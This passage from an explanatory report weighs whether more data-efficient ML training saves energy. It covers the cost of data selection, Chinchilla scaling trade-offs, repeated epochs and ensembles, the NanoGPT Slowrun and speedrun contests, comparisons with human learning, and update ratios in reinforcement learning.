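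That is a large gain in data efficiency, but it saved no compute. Every model was trained on 524 billion tokens, so a model given a tenth of the text went through it about 28 times. The evidence for a compute saving comes from the larger model, which matched the full-data model "70% faster" when trained on the best 60% of C4.

Sachdeva and colleagues acknowledge that scoring every document raises concerns about cost and carbon emissions, but reply that scoring needs only forward passes, can run at reduced numerical precision on small machines, and serves many later training runs. They don't report the energy used. By the rule of thumb for compute, scoring C4 with the model in the 70% result, which has about 3 billion parameters, takes roughly 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or 44% of the 2.5 × 10²¹ for a full training run. If "70% faster" means 70% fewer training steps, the first run saves more compute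 than scoring uses. If it means 1.7 times the speed, recovering that compute takes just over one run. Either way, the argument about later runs is sound, at least for a dataset as widely used as C4.

Developers usually have far more web text than they have the compute to train on. Selection then determines which text is used in the training run and leaves the run's length unchanged. A developer who keeps one document in ten has to score ten tokens for every token used in training. If the scoring model is as large as the model being trained, scoring takes more than three times as much compute as training, which is a good reason to filter web text with very small models.

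Small filters can use little energy compared with training. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (2026) reports that deduplicating and filtering 21 Common Crawl archives for a family of Arabic language models took 2.35 MWh on ordinary processors. Training the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, took 22.9 MWh. The filtering would offset its own energy use if it reduced that of the training run by about 10%, and it also produced text in dozens of other languages for later projects.

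Cleaning documents is an alternative to discarding them. In *RefineX* (2025), models trained on 10 billion tokens of edited text matched or beat models trained on 20 billion tokens of filtered text. That halves the training compute, but the comparison excludes the compute used for editing.

### Charging selection to the budget

In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, Yin and Rush (2024) counted the compute used to select fine-tuning data as part of the total compute budget. They trained more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and compared methods of choosing training examples relevant to a particular task. Matching words takes the least compute, almost none. Another method uses a small model to produce embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and compares them. A third uses perplexity, which needs a forward pass on every example. The method that takes the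 most compute calculates how training on each example would change the model and compares that with the change needed for the task, which also requires a backward pass.

When the number of training examples was fixed, the selection method that used the most compute performed best. When total compute was fixed, low-compute methods performed best for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. High-compute methods did better only at 70 billion parameters, because a 7-billion-parameter model still selected the data. Yin and Rush estimate that the trained model has to be about five times as large as the selecting model for perplexity-based selection to be worthwhile, and ten times as large for gradient-based selection. Sharing the gradient calculations among several tasks also helps, but at the smallest model size the gradient method needed 20 tasks to outperform the low-compute methods.

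The break-even formula can be used to compare these methods. For comparison, the last column uses an assumed saving of a quarter of the compute or energy of each later run.

| Selection method | Cost of selection ÷ cost of one full run | Runs needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Noor's text filter, 13-billion-parameter model | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| Perplexity, selecting and training with 7 billion parameters | 0.33 | 1.3 |
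| Ask-LLM, 3 billion parameters selecting for 800 million | 0.44 | 1.8 |
| Scores that need a full training run | 1 | 4 |
| Gradients, selecting and training with 7 billion parameters | 1.8 | 7 |

*Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) gives the same advice in general terms: expensive selection makes sense only if enough training follows to spread the cost.

### The best filter depends on the training budget

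A selection that works well for a short training run can limit the results of a long one. Wan, Zhang and Jin (2025), in *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection*, illustrate this with a small network that learns a curve made of a straight line plus a ripple. One dataset contains only points where the ripple is zero, and the other samples the whole curve. With little compute, the network does better when trained on the first dataset, because it learns the straight line quickly, but with more compute it does better on the second, because it has time to learn the ripple.

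Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found the same pattern in real text. They took a random sample of Common Crawl with 670 million tokens and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. The unfiltered text produced the worst models with little compute but the best with enough compute, provided the model had at least 330 million parameters and was trained on the text enough times. Results for the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, showed no sign that the unfiltered text would become the best choice.

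Their explanation is that filters throw out useful information along with the junk, and a large model can learn from the useful information without much interference from the junk. Even adding documents with their words shuffled helped the larger models. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France, for example, still has "France" and "Paris" close together.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports the same effect even in runs that used each document only once. Keeping only the top 3% of documents worked best at small compute budgets, but looser filters worked better as compute grew.

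Mohri and colleagues predict that training on all of a 240-trillion-token Common Crawl collection would beat training on a standard filtered version only at around 10³⁰ FLOPs, some 2,000 times the compute of the largest pretraining run for which they cite an estimate. At the efficiency of the nanochat run, that would take about 700 terawatt-hours of electricity, more than Germany uses in a year. Below that point, filtering gives a better model for the same compute, so it mostly helps developers who want to save energy. But a developer who keeps scaling up will want to put back some of the discarded text, so filtering does not permanently reduce the amount of text that developers want.

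### Active learning and its emissions

*Potentials and Limitations of Active Learning* reports the measured electricity use of active learning on twelve text datasets of about 4,200 to 212,000 examples each. Each experiment began with labels for 1% of the available examples and added labels for 50 more at a time, usually until 10% were labeled. Each round retrained the model and then processed the remaining examples to choose the next 50.

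On most of the datasets, the resulting models were nearly as accurate as models trained on the full dataset, but producing them usually caused more emissions. Just going through the unlabelled examples caused up to 4.9 times the emissions of training once on the full dataset.

The number of forward passes explains most of this. The full training runs lasted three epochs, which use as much compute as nine forward passes per example. Each round of active learning makes one forward pass over nearly all the examples, so after about nine rounds the search has used as much compute as full training. A dataset of 23,500 examples, with 70% available for training, needs about 30 rounds to raise the selected share from 1% to 10%. Only the smallest datasets needed few enough rounds to keep the search's compute use low.

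Selecting examples in fewer, larger rounds or from a smaller pool brought emissions below those of full training in some settings. On that same dataset, adding 250 examples at a time or searching only 70% of the pool was enough by itself. Each change lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, by only about 0.02.

Training on a random 5.6% of the data, on average, gave an F1 score only 0.05 below that of the full dataset, and active learning improved on random selection by 0.03. Much of the apparent benefit came from datasets that were far larger than the task required. Active learning can still be worthwhile where labels are expensive, but it then saves wages and may well increase emissions.

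### Rare cases, bias and generative models

Pruning can remove rare but important examples without much change in average accuracy. A self-driving car, for instance, has to handle situations that appear in only a few of its training images, and a method designed to remove redundant images may also remove some of these. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that safety-critical systems often need large and varied datasets, and that removing demonstrations from a small robotics dataset may do more harm than good. They add that robotics datasets have grown quickly and that researchers have since applied data selection to them successfully.

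The risk depends a good deal on the method. Liu and Han found that on retinal images, several methods, including random selection, used 5% of the data and stayed within one percentage point of the accuracy reached with all of it, while accuracy with EL2N fell to 28%. For text, Sachdeva and colleagues found that perplexity filters can reject well-written documents on niche subjects because the wording is unusual. Ask-LLM kept some of these documents, including a detailed description of an art installation in Manchester.

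Pruning can also amplify bias if it removes more of a group that is already small. Wilson and colleagues reply that selection can also correct bias. They trained a classifier on handwritten digits in which 99% of the samples had a colour that indicated the digit, so the model could learn the colour and ignore the shape. Selecting equal numbers from the majority and minority groups, or giving the minority more weight, made the classifier more accurate on digits in other colours than random selection did. They describe this as a toy example, and it relies on knowing which group each sample belongs to, which nobody knows for most large datasets.

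Generative models need more complete training data than classifiers, because an image generator has to reproduce fine detail and unusual cases, while a classifier only has to tell a cat from a dog, for example. Wilson and colleagues concede that a subset good enough for classification may not be good enough for generation, and that their results may not carry over to the text and mixed datasets used to train the largest models. Experiments by Mohri and colleagues suggest that this concern is justified for language models trained with ample compute, since the text that the filters removed was useful.

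## Language models that learn more from a fixed text

Developers can try to get more from each token instead of leaving text out. They can train a larger model, go through the text more often, or train several models and combine them. All of these take extra compute, so a run that needs less text may use more energy, which would reverse step 2 of the argument.

### The Chinchilla formula

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. The higher the probability that the model gives to the tokens that actually come next, the lower the loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

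L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, each read once. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict every next word. The middle term is the loss from having too small a model, and the last term is the loss from having too little text. A and B are constants. Because the exponents are small, doubling the model cuts the middle term by only 21%, and doubling the text cuts the last term by only 18%.

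The formula is named after Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their findings. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, using about the same amount of training compute. Most developers at the time were enlarging their models while still training them on around 300 billion tokens. This unintentionally saved text but used more compute than was needed to reach the same performance.

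### Trading text for a larger model

Many combinations of model size and text give the same loss. The cheapest is the one with the smallest N × D, since compute is about 6 × N × D. Making the model 1% larger lowers the model term by about 0.34%, and adding 1% more text lowers the text term by about 0.28%. Either change adds 1% to the compute. At the cheapest combination both changes must lower the loss by the same amount, or the developer could save compute by having a little more of one and less of the other. So

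0.34 × A/N^0.34 = 0.28 × B/D^0.28

The model term therefore makes up 0.28 ÷ 0.62, or 45%, of the loss above E, and the text term makes up 55%. These shares are the same for small and large models, so the relative increase in compute from moving away from the most compute-efficient combination depends only on the exponents.

Suppose a developer starts with the combination of model size and text that needs the least compute to reach a given loss, then halves the text. The text term grows by a factor of 2^0.28, or 1.21, which takes it from 55% to 67% of the original total. To keep the loss the same, the model term has to shrink from 45% to 33%, which requires a model 2.43 times as large. Training then takes 0.5 × 2.43 = 1.21 times as much compute, an increase of 21%.

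The worked example has 600 million parameters and 12 billion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, the same ratio as Chinchilla. If that combination uses the least energy for the performance it reaches, halving the text would mean training a model with about 1.5 billion parameters on 6 billion tokens, which would use 37 kWh instead of 30.

Cutting the text further, to a quarter of the original amount, requires a model about 12 times as large and 3.1 times the compute. Below roughly 12% of the original text, the text term alone exceeds the entire starting loss above E, and no model is large enough to make up for it.

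The same trade exists in the other direction. A model half the size needs 2.4 times as much text to reach the same loss, and again 21% more compute. Developers often choose this because a smaller model uses less energy each time somebody uses it. Step 2 can hold for them, because going back to the larger model would cut the text by 59% and the compute by 17%. Whether a larger model with less text saves or wastes compute therefore depends on how much text per parameter the developer was using before.

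### How far to trust the exponents

The published exponents are slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original figures and refitted the formula, getting exponents of 0.3478 for model size and 0.3658 for text. Hoffmann and colleagues' optimiser had stopped too early, as one of them later confirmed, and their rounding of the text exponent noticeably worsened the predictions. Their fit implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should read about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the new fit implies about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

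With the corrected exponents, saving text takes somewhat more compute.

| Text, compared with the cheapest run | Model size, 2022 exponents | Compute, 2022 exponents | Model size, 2024 exponents | Compute, 2024 exponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | 1.4 times | 1.03 times | 1.4 times | 1.03 times |
| Half | 2.4 times | 1.21 times | 2.5 times | 1.26 times |
| A quarter | 12 times | 3.1 times | 17 times | 4.3 times |
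| An eighth | about 12,000 times | about 1,500 times | impossible | impossible |

The limit moves from 1/8.5 of the text to about 1/7. At the other end, a developer can use a quarter less text with only 3% more compute, which is worthwhile if the text is expensive.

Some researchers also doubt the shape of the formula. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula predicts poorly when fitted to small runs and applied to much larger ones. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which the value of more text depends on the size of the model. On one large collection of training runs, the new formula roughly halved the errors for combinations within the range already covered. The figures for half the text are probably about right, because they describe models close to ones people have trained. The lower limit deserves much less trust, because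 it describes an infinitely large model.

### Reading the same text again

The formula assumes that the model is trained on each token once, but a developer who is short of text can train on it several times. For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models, some for up to 1,500 epochs, to measure how much models learn from repeated text.

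Repeating the training text a few times barely harms a language model's performance. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on the same 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens. This is a fourfold gain in data efficiency, but it saves no energy because both models processed the same number of tokens.

With more epochs, repeats lose their value. Muennighoff and colleagues describe this with a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

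equivalent fresh tokens = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first epoch, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. Training for four epochs is worth as much as training once on 3.7 times as much fresh text, and training for sixteen is worth as much as training once on about 10.5 times as much. However many epochs are used, this multiple never exceeds 16. Sixteen epochs therefore take about one and a half times as much compute as a single pass over fresh text of the same value.

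Training a model to learn as much as possible from a fixed text takes much more compute. With 100 million tokens, the compute-optimal model for a single epoch has about 7 million parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues got the lowest loss with 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs, which took about 7,000 times the compute. By their formula, the result can't be better than that of a model 16 times the size of the single-epoch one, trained on 16 times as much fresh text, because extra parameters lose their value even faster than repeats do. Training that larger model would take 16 × 16 = 256 times the compute used for the small one. If the formula holds that far out, the shortage of text raised the compute by a factor of at least 27.

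*Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging* (2026) reports a similar result in particle physics. Models learning to identify which particle produced a spray of debris in a collider needed roughly ten times as much compute to reach the same loss when they trained on repeated data instead of fresh data.

Researchers disagree about how to use compute once text runs short. Muennighoff and colleagues recommend adding epochs faster than parameters. In their test with 25 billion distinct tokens, a model 27% smaller than the Chinchilla formula suggests, trained for more epochs, had a lower loss than a model of the suggested size. But their formula leaves out overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty for overfitting, which implies that repeating the text beyond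 a certain number of times does harm and that the compute is better used on a larger model.

*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) offers developers a formula for minimising the combined cost of text and compute. If text is free, the formula gives the same answer as Chinchilla's. As text becomes more expensive, the cheapest choice shifts towards less text and more epochs. Kandpal and Raffel called for this kind of "price-optimal" training.

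### Training as if compute were free

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) treats training on a fixed text with unlimited compute as a separate problem from the one that the Chinchilla formula addresses. The best-known attempt at it is *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026), which looked for the best model that anyone could train on 200 million tokens of web text, whatever the compute.

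Kim and colleagues found that the standard approach of adding epochs and parameters soon stopped working. Their model with 1.4 billion parameters was worse than the one with 600 million, probably because it overfitted. They fixed this with stronger weight decay, which makes memorising harder by pulling every parameter slightly towards zero at each update. Their largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. Bigger models then kept improving up to 1.4 billion parameters, 140 times the size that Chinchilla's ratio would suggest for so little text.

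Kim and colleagues then tried ensembles, which average the predictions of several models trained separately on the same text from different random starting values. The models make partly different mistakes, and averaging cancels some of them. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the researchers estimated a single model of unlimited size would do.

To express these gains as data efficiency, they estimated how much text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss.

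| Recipe, on 200 million tokens | Text the standard recipe would need |
|---|---|
| One model with 1.4 billion parameters and strong weight decay | 2.09 times as much |
| One infinitely large model (estimated) | 2.29 times as much |
| Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each | 3.75 times as much |
| Infinitely many infinitely large models (estimated) | 5.17 times as much |

Kim and colleagues got the paper's headline figure, 5.17, by fitting curves to the losses of larger and larger ensembles, then fitting another curve to the limits of those curves. This is a reasonable way to compare methods with unlimited compute, though they warn that the estimates are noisy. But nobody can train infinitely many infinitely large models, so the figure can't be evidence of an energy saving.

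Kim and colleagues actually trained the ensemble of five, so its compute can be estimated. They trained ensemble members for about twice as many epochs as suited a single model, or sixteen at this size. The estimated total is 6 × 1.4 billion × 200 million × 16 × 5, or 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The standard recipe would need 750 million tokens to match it. With the settings that worked best on the smaller text, 600 million parameters and four epochs, it would take 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, about a twelfth as much. If the extra text called for 1.4 billion parameters, it would take about a fifth as much. The ensemble therefore needs far less text but several times the energy.

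Kim and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that their work may increase the compute developers use for pre-training, the main stage of training a language model. They don't present the work as a way to save energy.

An ensemble also takes more compute to use, since every member has to process every token. Kim and colleagues reduced this by distillation. They had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained a single new model on a mixture of that text and the original. The new model was an eighth of the ensemble's size and kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model of the same size. It takes less energy to use than the ensemble, but the energy needed to produce it includes training the eight models, generating the text and training the new model.

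One experiment by Kim and colleagues may have saved compute as well as text. In the 2025 version of the paper, they continued the training of Llama 3.2 3B, an existing model from Meta, on mathematical text. An ensemble of four models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.4% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on all 73 billion. If each of the four made no more than four passes over the text, together they processed at most 64 billion tokens. The comparison favors the ensemble, though, because the model trained on 73 billion tokens used another team's settings, and Kim and colleagues had found better ones. Just updating the model after smaller batches of text raised its score from 30.6% to 34.5% when it was trained on 4 billion tokens.

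### Ten times less text in the Slowrun

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) turned the same problem into a public contest. Contestants get 100 million tokens from FineWeb, a collection of cleaned web pages, and the lowest loss on other FineWeb text wins. Three tracks have time limits of fifteen minutes, one hour and two hours on eight H100s. The unlimited track allows up to 64 H100s for a week.

On 19 March 2026, Q Labs announced a record tenfold gain in data efficiency. It trained an ensemble of ten models, each with 1.8 billion parameters, that matched the performance a standard model would need a billion tokens to reach. Halfway through training, the models began running some of their layers several times for each token, which adds computation without adding parameters or text.

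The record-setting ensemble took about 44 hours on 16 H100s, or 704 GPU-hours. According to Q Labs, a small standard model takes 30 seconds on eight H100s to make one pass over the 100 million tokens. The same model would need five minutes, or 0.67 GPU-hours, to read a billion tokens, so the ensemble used about 1,000 times as much compute. The standard model might have to be larger to make good use of the extra text, and if it were ten times as large, the ratio would fall to about 100. With the overheads of the worked example, the ensemble used about 880 kWh and the standard run would use 0.8 to 8 kWh, so training on a tenth of the text raised energy use by a factor of about 100 to 1,000.

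Some of that extra compute may turn out to be unnecessary, because better methods can later achieve the same gains with less energy. In February, an ensemble of eight models took 6 hours and 44 minutes to reach a loss of 3.264. By 18 March, a contestant on the one-hour track had reached 3.252 on the same hardware, with improvements such as a better activation function and averaging the parameters during training. The one-hour record fell from 3.402 to 3.195 in two months.

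On the unlimited track, however, contestants kept adding compute. The 23 April record, a loss of 3.001, took 68 hours on 32 H100s, three times the GPU-hours of the 19 March record.

### When text and compute fall together

The Slowrun reverses an older contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, whose rules and records are in Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues' *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024). Speedrun contestants can train on as much text as they want and must reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb as fast as possible on eight H100s. They may change the model and the training method but not the text.

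The starting point in May 2024 took 45 minutes and 10 billion tokens. By late October 2025, the record was 2 minutes and 20 seconds with 0.73 billion tokens, which is 19 times less time and 14 times fewer tokens. At the power draw of the worked example, energy use fell from 7.5 kWh to 0.4 kWh.

One of the main improvements was Muon, an optimiser (the procedure that turns measured errors into changes to the parameters). According to *Modded-NanoGPT*, Muon is about 1.5 times as data-efficient as the usual optimiser and adds less than 2% to the running time. Step 2 holds almost exactly for an improvement like this. Other changes made the computation faster without improving data efficiency, which helps to explain why training time fell further than the number of training tokens.

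These models are small, and part of the gain comes from modernising a design that dated from GPT-2. Jordan and colleagues expect some of the tricks to fail at larger scale. When they applied an early version of the method to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it matched GPT-2 for $233 instead of $576. This 60% saving is large, but well short of the gains on the smallest model.

The speedrun also gives a rough check on the compute estimate for the Slowrun. On its track for medium-sized models, contestants reached a loss of 2.92 in 24.5 minutes, or 3.3 GPU-hours, beating the Slowrun ensemble's 3.045 while using about a 200th of the compute. The losses aren't strictly comparable, since the contests may divide text into tokens differently, but the compute ratio falls within the estimated range.

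Q Labs acknowledge that the speedrun improved data efficiency, since training on less text is one way to finish sooner. They object that a race against the clock rules out any method that learns more by computing for longer. This objection is fair if text is the scarce resource, but a contest meant to save energy should rule those methods out.

### Why laboratories want to need less text

Laboratories have a good reason to use extra compute to improve data efficiency. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used for pre-training grows fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by 3%. Chinchilla's results suggest that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with four times the compute should use twice the text. At these rates, a developer would want 32 times as much text after five years, but the web would have only 16% more.

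Forecasts of when text will run out have been unreliable. Muennighoff and colleagues cited one that high-quality English text would be exhausted by 2024, but developers have since found other training data, including text generated by models. Useful text is still scarce relative to compute, however, and a laboratory with more compute than text has little interest in saving compute. It wants to use the surplus to build a better model, and greater data efficiency lets it benefit from a larger training run.

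Training text is already severely short for many languages. Muennighoff and colleagues note that only about 100 million tokens remain for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian after filtering one large web collection. A team building a model for one of these languages can't solve the shortage by crawling more of the web. Even a large increase in compute may be worthwhile for such a team, and the total is small because the models are small.

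### The comparison with human learning

People learn language from much less data than language models do. In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimated that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Patel calls this close to a millionfold difference, which is at the high end, since the factor is 50,000 at ten trillion tokens and 500,000 at a hundred trillion. Patel adds that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice.

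A common reply is that larger models are more data-efficient, and the brain, with about 100 trillion connections, is larger than any current model. Patel answers that, by the Chinchilla formula, even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much text, which is close to the limit of one 8.5th given above. The formula describes only one way of training, though, and Kim and colleagues and the Slowrun contestants made gains by changing the method. But the gains they reported, about tenfold for training from scratch and 17.5-fold for continued training on mathematical text, are far smaller than the gap between models and people. Patel's broader conclusion that scaling up current models won't close the gap looks sound.

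Some people think that evolution did the equivalent of pre-training. Patel replies that the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, too little to store a trained model, and may instead specify how the brain learns. Others count everything that children see and touch as data, which would bring a child's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But people who are born deaf or blind miss much of this data and are no less intelligent. Gwern makes the same point in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, and also doubts that choosing what to explore explains why children learn so efficiently. In principle, choosing well could account for the whole gap in data efficiency between children and models, but what children choose doesn't look especially informative.

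Several replies to Patel accept the numbers but dispute the comparison. One commenter in an online discussion opened by crescit_eundo (2026) argued that human learning is more fairly compared with how a trained model learns from examples in its prompt. A model can learn a new programming language this way from a few samples, though only within the limits of what it can keep track of at once. oneill c, in *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, likewise argues that the gap measures "the wrong loop". These replies have some merit for a model that already exists, but learning from a prompt doesn't reduce the text or energy needed to train the model in the first place.

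A commenter on Patel's essay compared the pursuit of data efficiency to a career spent fixing weaknesses instead of using strengths. Patel partly agrees. A person who had to read all the public code on GitHub to become a competent programmer would never be worth training, but a model can do so once and then serve billions of sessions, so very inefficient training can still be profitable for a laboratory.

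It is an open question whether a model as data-efficient as a person would also save energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or roughly 3 MWh over 18 years, which is less than a 400th of the energy used in the main training stage of Olmo 3 32B. But the brain is very different hardware from a computer, and a contributor to the discussion of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* expects human-like learning in machines to take more compute of some kind.

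Training on a small text can still use a lot of compute. By the rule of thumb for compute, a model with 100 trillion parameters, one for each connection in the brain, would use 1.2 × 10²³ FLOPs to read 200 million tokens once, about a fifth of what Chinchilla used. More than five passes, or an ensemble of more than five such models, would use more compute than Chinchilla did, with 7,000 times less text.

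## Reinforcement learning in games, simulators and robots

A reinforcement learner has to produce its own samples by acting, unlike a language model, which learns from text that people have already written. Each step uses electricity to run a game, a simulator or a robot, so needing fewer steps saves some energy. However, most methods that need fewer steps do more computation on each one, and the extra computation can use more energy than the avoided steps would have.

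### Acting and updating

To act, a neural network takes in the state of the environment, such as the screen of a video game, and chooses an action. The environment then moves forward one step and returns a new state and a reward. To update the network, the learner uses recorded steps to adjust its parameters so that it chooses better actions.

Value-based algorithms do this by predicting how much reward each action will bring in the long run. Suppose a network predicts that a move will bring 10 more points. After the move, it has gained 1 point and predicts another 12, so the first prediction was probably 3 points too low, and the update raises it.

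The energy of a training run is

energy = steps × (energy to act + u × energy per update)

where u is the updates-to-data ratio, the number of updates for each new step.

Some algorithms can learn from fewer steps by reusing them. They keep steps in a replay buffer and draw a random batch from it for each update, whereas PPO soon discards its steps. With one update per step and batches of 256, the learner processes each step 256 times on average.

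A learner can also make more updates per step, but the benefit is limited because the network may overfit to the stored steps. After very many updates, it may also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new predictions late in training. Some methods counter this by periodically resetting the network.

A third way is to learn a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to each action. The learner can then practise on simulated steps generated by this model. These steps don't count as samples, but generating them takes computation, much like the synthetic text that developers generate for language models.

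### The trade between steps and compute

Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, measured how the number of updates affects the number of steps. They trained value-based algorithms on twelve simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk, and fitted this formula:

D = Dmin + (b/u)^a

D is the number of steps needed to reach a chosen score, and Dmin is the number needed however many updates the learner makes. The constants a and b describe how quickly extra updates reduce the rest. The compute for the updates is

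C = 10 × N × B × u × D

where N is the number of parameters and B is the batch size. The factor is 10 instead of the 6 used for language models because each update takes three forward passes and one backward pass. The formula leaves out the cost of acting.

Each value of u gives one combination of steps and compute that reaches the same score, and these combinations form a curve. A developer with a slow robot would choose a point with few steps and a lot of compute, while one with a fast simulator would choose more steps and less compute. Rybkin and colleagues found the curves regular enough to predict results for ratios they had left out of the fit.

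Suppose a task has a Dmin of 100,000 and an exponent a of 0.5, and takes 400,000 steps with one update per step. The part above Dmin is 300,000 steps. Making four updates per step divides that part by 4^0.5, or 2, so the learner needs 250,000 steps in total, 37.5% fewer. If the batch size stays the same, compute rises to 4 × 250,000 ÷ 400,000, or 2.5 times the original amount.

The effect on energy depends on how much energy acting uses. The last two columns of this table compare total energy for two simulators. In the first, each step of acting uses as much energy as one update, and in the second, it uses as much as 20 updates.

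| Updates per step | Steps needed | Compute for updates | Total energy, cheap simulator | Total energy, expensive simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 250,000 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 0.71 times |
| 16 | 175,000 | 7 times | 3.7 times | 0.75 times |
| 64 | 137,500 | 22 times | 11 times | 1.4 times |

Going from one update per step to four saves energy in this example only if acting for one step uses more than four times as much energy as one update. Even with the energy-intensive simulator, the savings eventually disappear as updates per step increase, because the number of steps can't fall below 100,000 but the total number of updates keeps growing.

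### When steps and compute fall together

The table assumes a constant batch size, but Rybkin and colleagues found that the best batch size shrinks as u grows. More updates and larger batches both make the learner go over the same stored steps more often, so smaller batches help to prevent overfitting. The best batch size is roughly proportional to u^(−c), where c is another fitted constant. Compute is then proportional to

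u^(1−c) × D

Raising u by 1% raises u^(1−c) by (1 − c)%. It lowers D by a% times the share of the steps above Dmin, since only that part shrinks. Steps and compute therefore fall together only if

a × (D − Dmin)/D > 1 − c

With a constant batch size, c is zero, so a would have to be greater than 1. In the example, the left side starts at 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.375, so a small increase in u saves compute only if c is above 0.625. The share above Dmin shrinks as u increases, so going from one update to four saves compute only if c is above 0.66.

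On two sets of tasks, the fitted values of c were well below that.

| Tasks | a | c | Change in steps, from one update to four | Change in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control | 0.74 | 0.47 | −23% | +61% |
| OpenAI Gym | 0.69 | 0.33 | −45% | +40% |

Smaller batches greatly reduce the extra compute needed to learn from fewer steps, but they don't eliminate it. With constant batches, compute would have risen to 3.1 and 2.2 times the original amount. For a DeepMind Control task in which a simulated cheetah learns to run, the fit gives 544,000 steps and batches of 565 at one update per step, and 419,000 steps and batches of 294 at four updates per step. The learner therefore processes each step almost 1,200 times on average, up from 565.

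When updates are rare, making them more frequent can reduce both steps and compute. Rybkin and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm in Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs many copies of a robot in parallel on a GPU. They tried ratios from one update per 65,536 steps up to one per 1,024. By their fit, doubling the lowest ratio cuts the steps by over 40% and the compute by about 30%. The learner was making so little use of each step that an extra update saved more compute than it used. This is one task, but the formula gives a similar result for DeepMind Control. There, raising the ratio should reduce both steps and compute until the learner makes about one update per eight steps, if the fit holds that far below the tested range.

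### Larger networks

A larger network can also learn from fewer steps. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) added a term for network size to the formula, so that the number of steps needed falls as either the network or the updates-to-data ratio grows. For the same compute, raising only the updates-to-data ratio took 26% more steps on average than the best combination of the two, and enlarging only the network took 11% more. They suggest starting with a larger network and a mild increase in updates.

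The best batch size also depends on network size, as larger batches made small networks perform worse and large networks perform better. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the way a value-based learner uses its own predictions to correct itself. A small network makes poor predictions, and larger batches fit it more closely to its own mistakes. To test this, they trained a separate network on the main network's predictions. When the main network was small, even a much larger separate network generalised badly too.

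Their compute formula leaves out batch size, because a GPU can process a batch in parallel and larger batches hardly lengthen the run. This is reasonable if the goal is to save time but not if it is to save energy, since a batch twice as large still takes twice the arithmetic. The omission could matter a lot, because at eight updates per step the best batch size varied about 40-fold between network sizes.

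Their own results suggest that smaller batches could save compute, even though they require more steps. Batches between a sixteenth and an eighth of the recommended size needed 52% more steps. By the formula that includes batch size, those runs would take at least 80% less compute for updates. The energy saving would be smaller, because small batches leave much of a GPU idle, but it could still be substantial with a simulator that takes little compute.

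Fu and colleagues also found that many combinations of network size and updates performed about equally well. Developers can therefore often skip an exhaustive search for the best settings, which saves whole training runs.

### Learning Atari games in two hours

Researchers often measure data efficiency with Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games. The learner gets 100,000 steps in each game, or 1.85 hours of play (*Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*, 2025). The conventional Atari benchmark allows 50 million steps, or about 39 days of play (*Uncovering RL Integration in SSL Loss*, 2024). Human testers practised each game for about two hours (*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, 2021), so Atari 100k also allows learners to be compared with people who had a similar amount of practice.

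The usual score is

(agent's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

so 0 means no better than random play and 1 means as good as the human testers. *Simulus* (2025) describes a learner with a world model that scored above 1 in 13 of the 26 games. Its results were very uneven. It scored about 5 in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks, but only 0.07 in Alien, a maze game.

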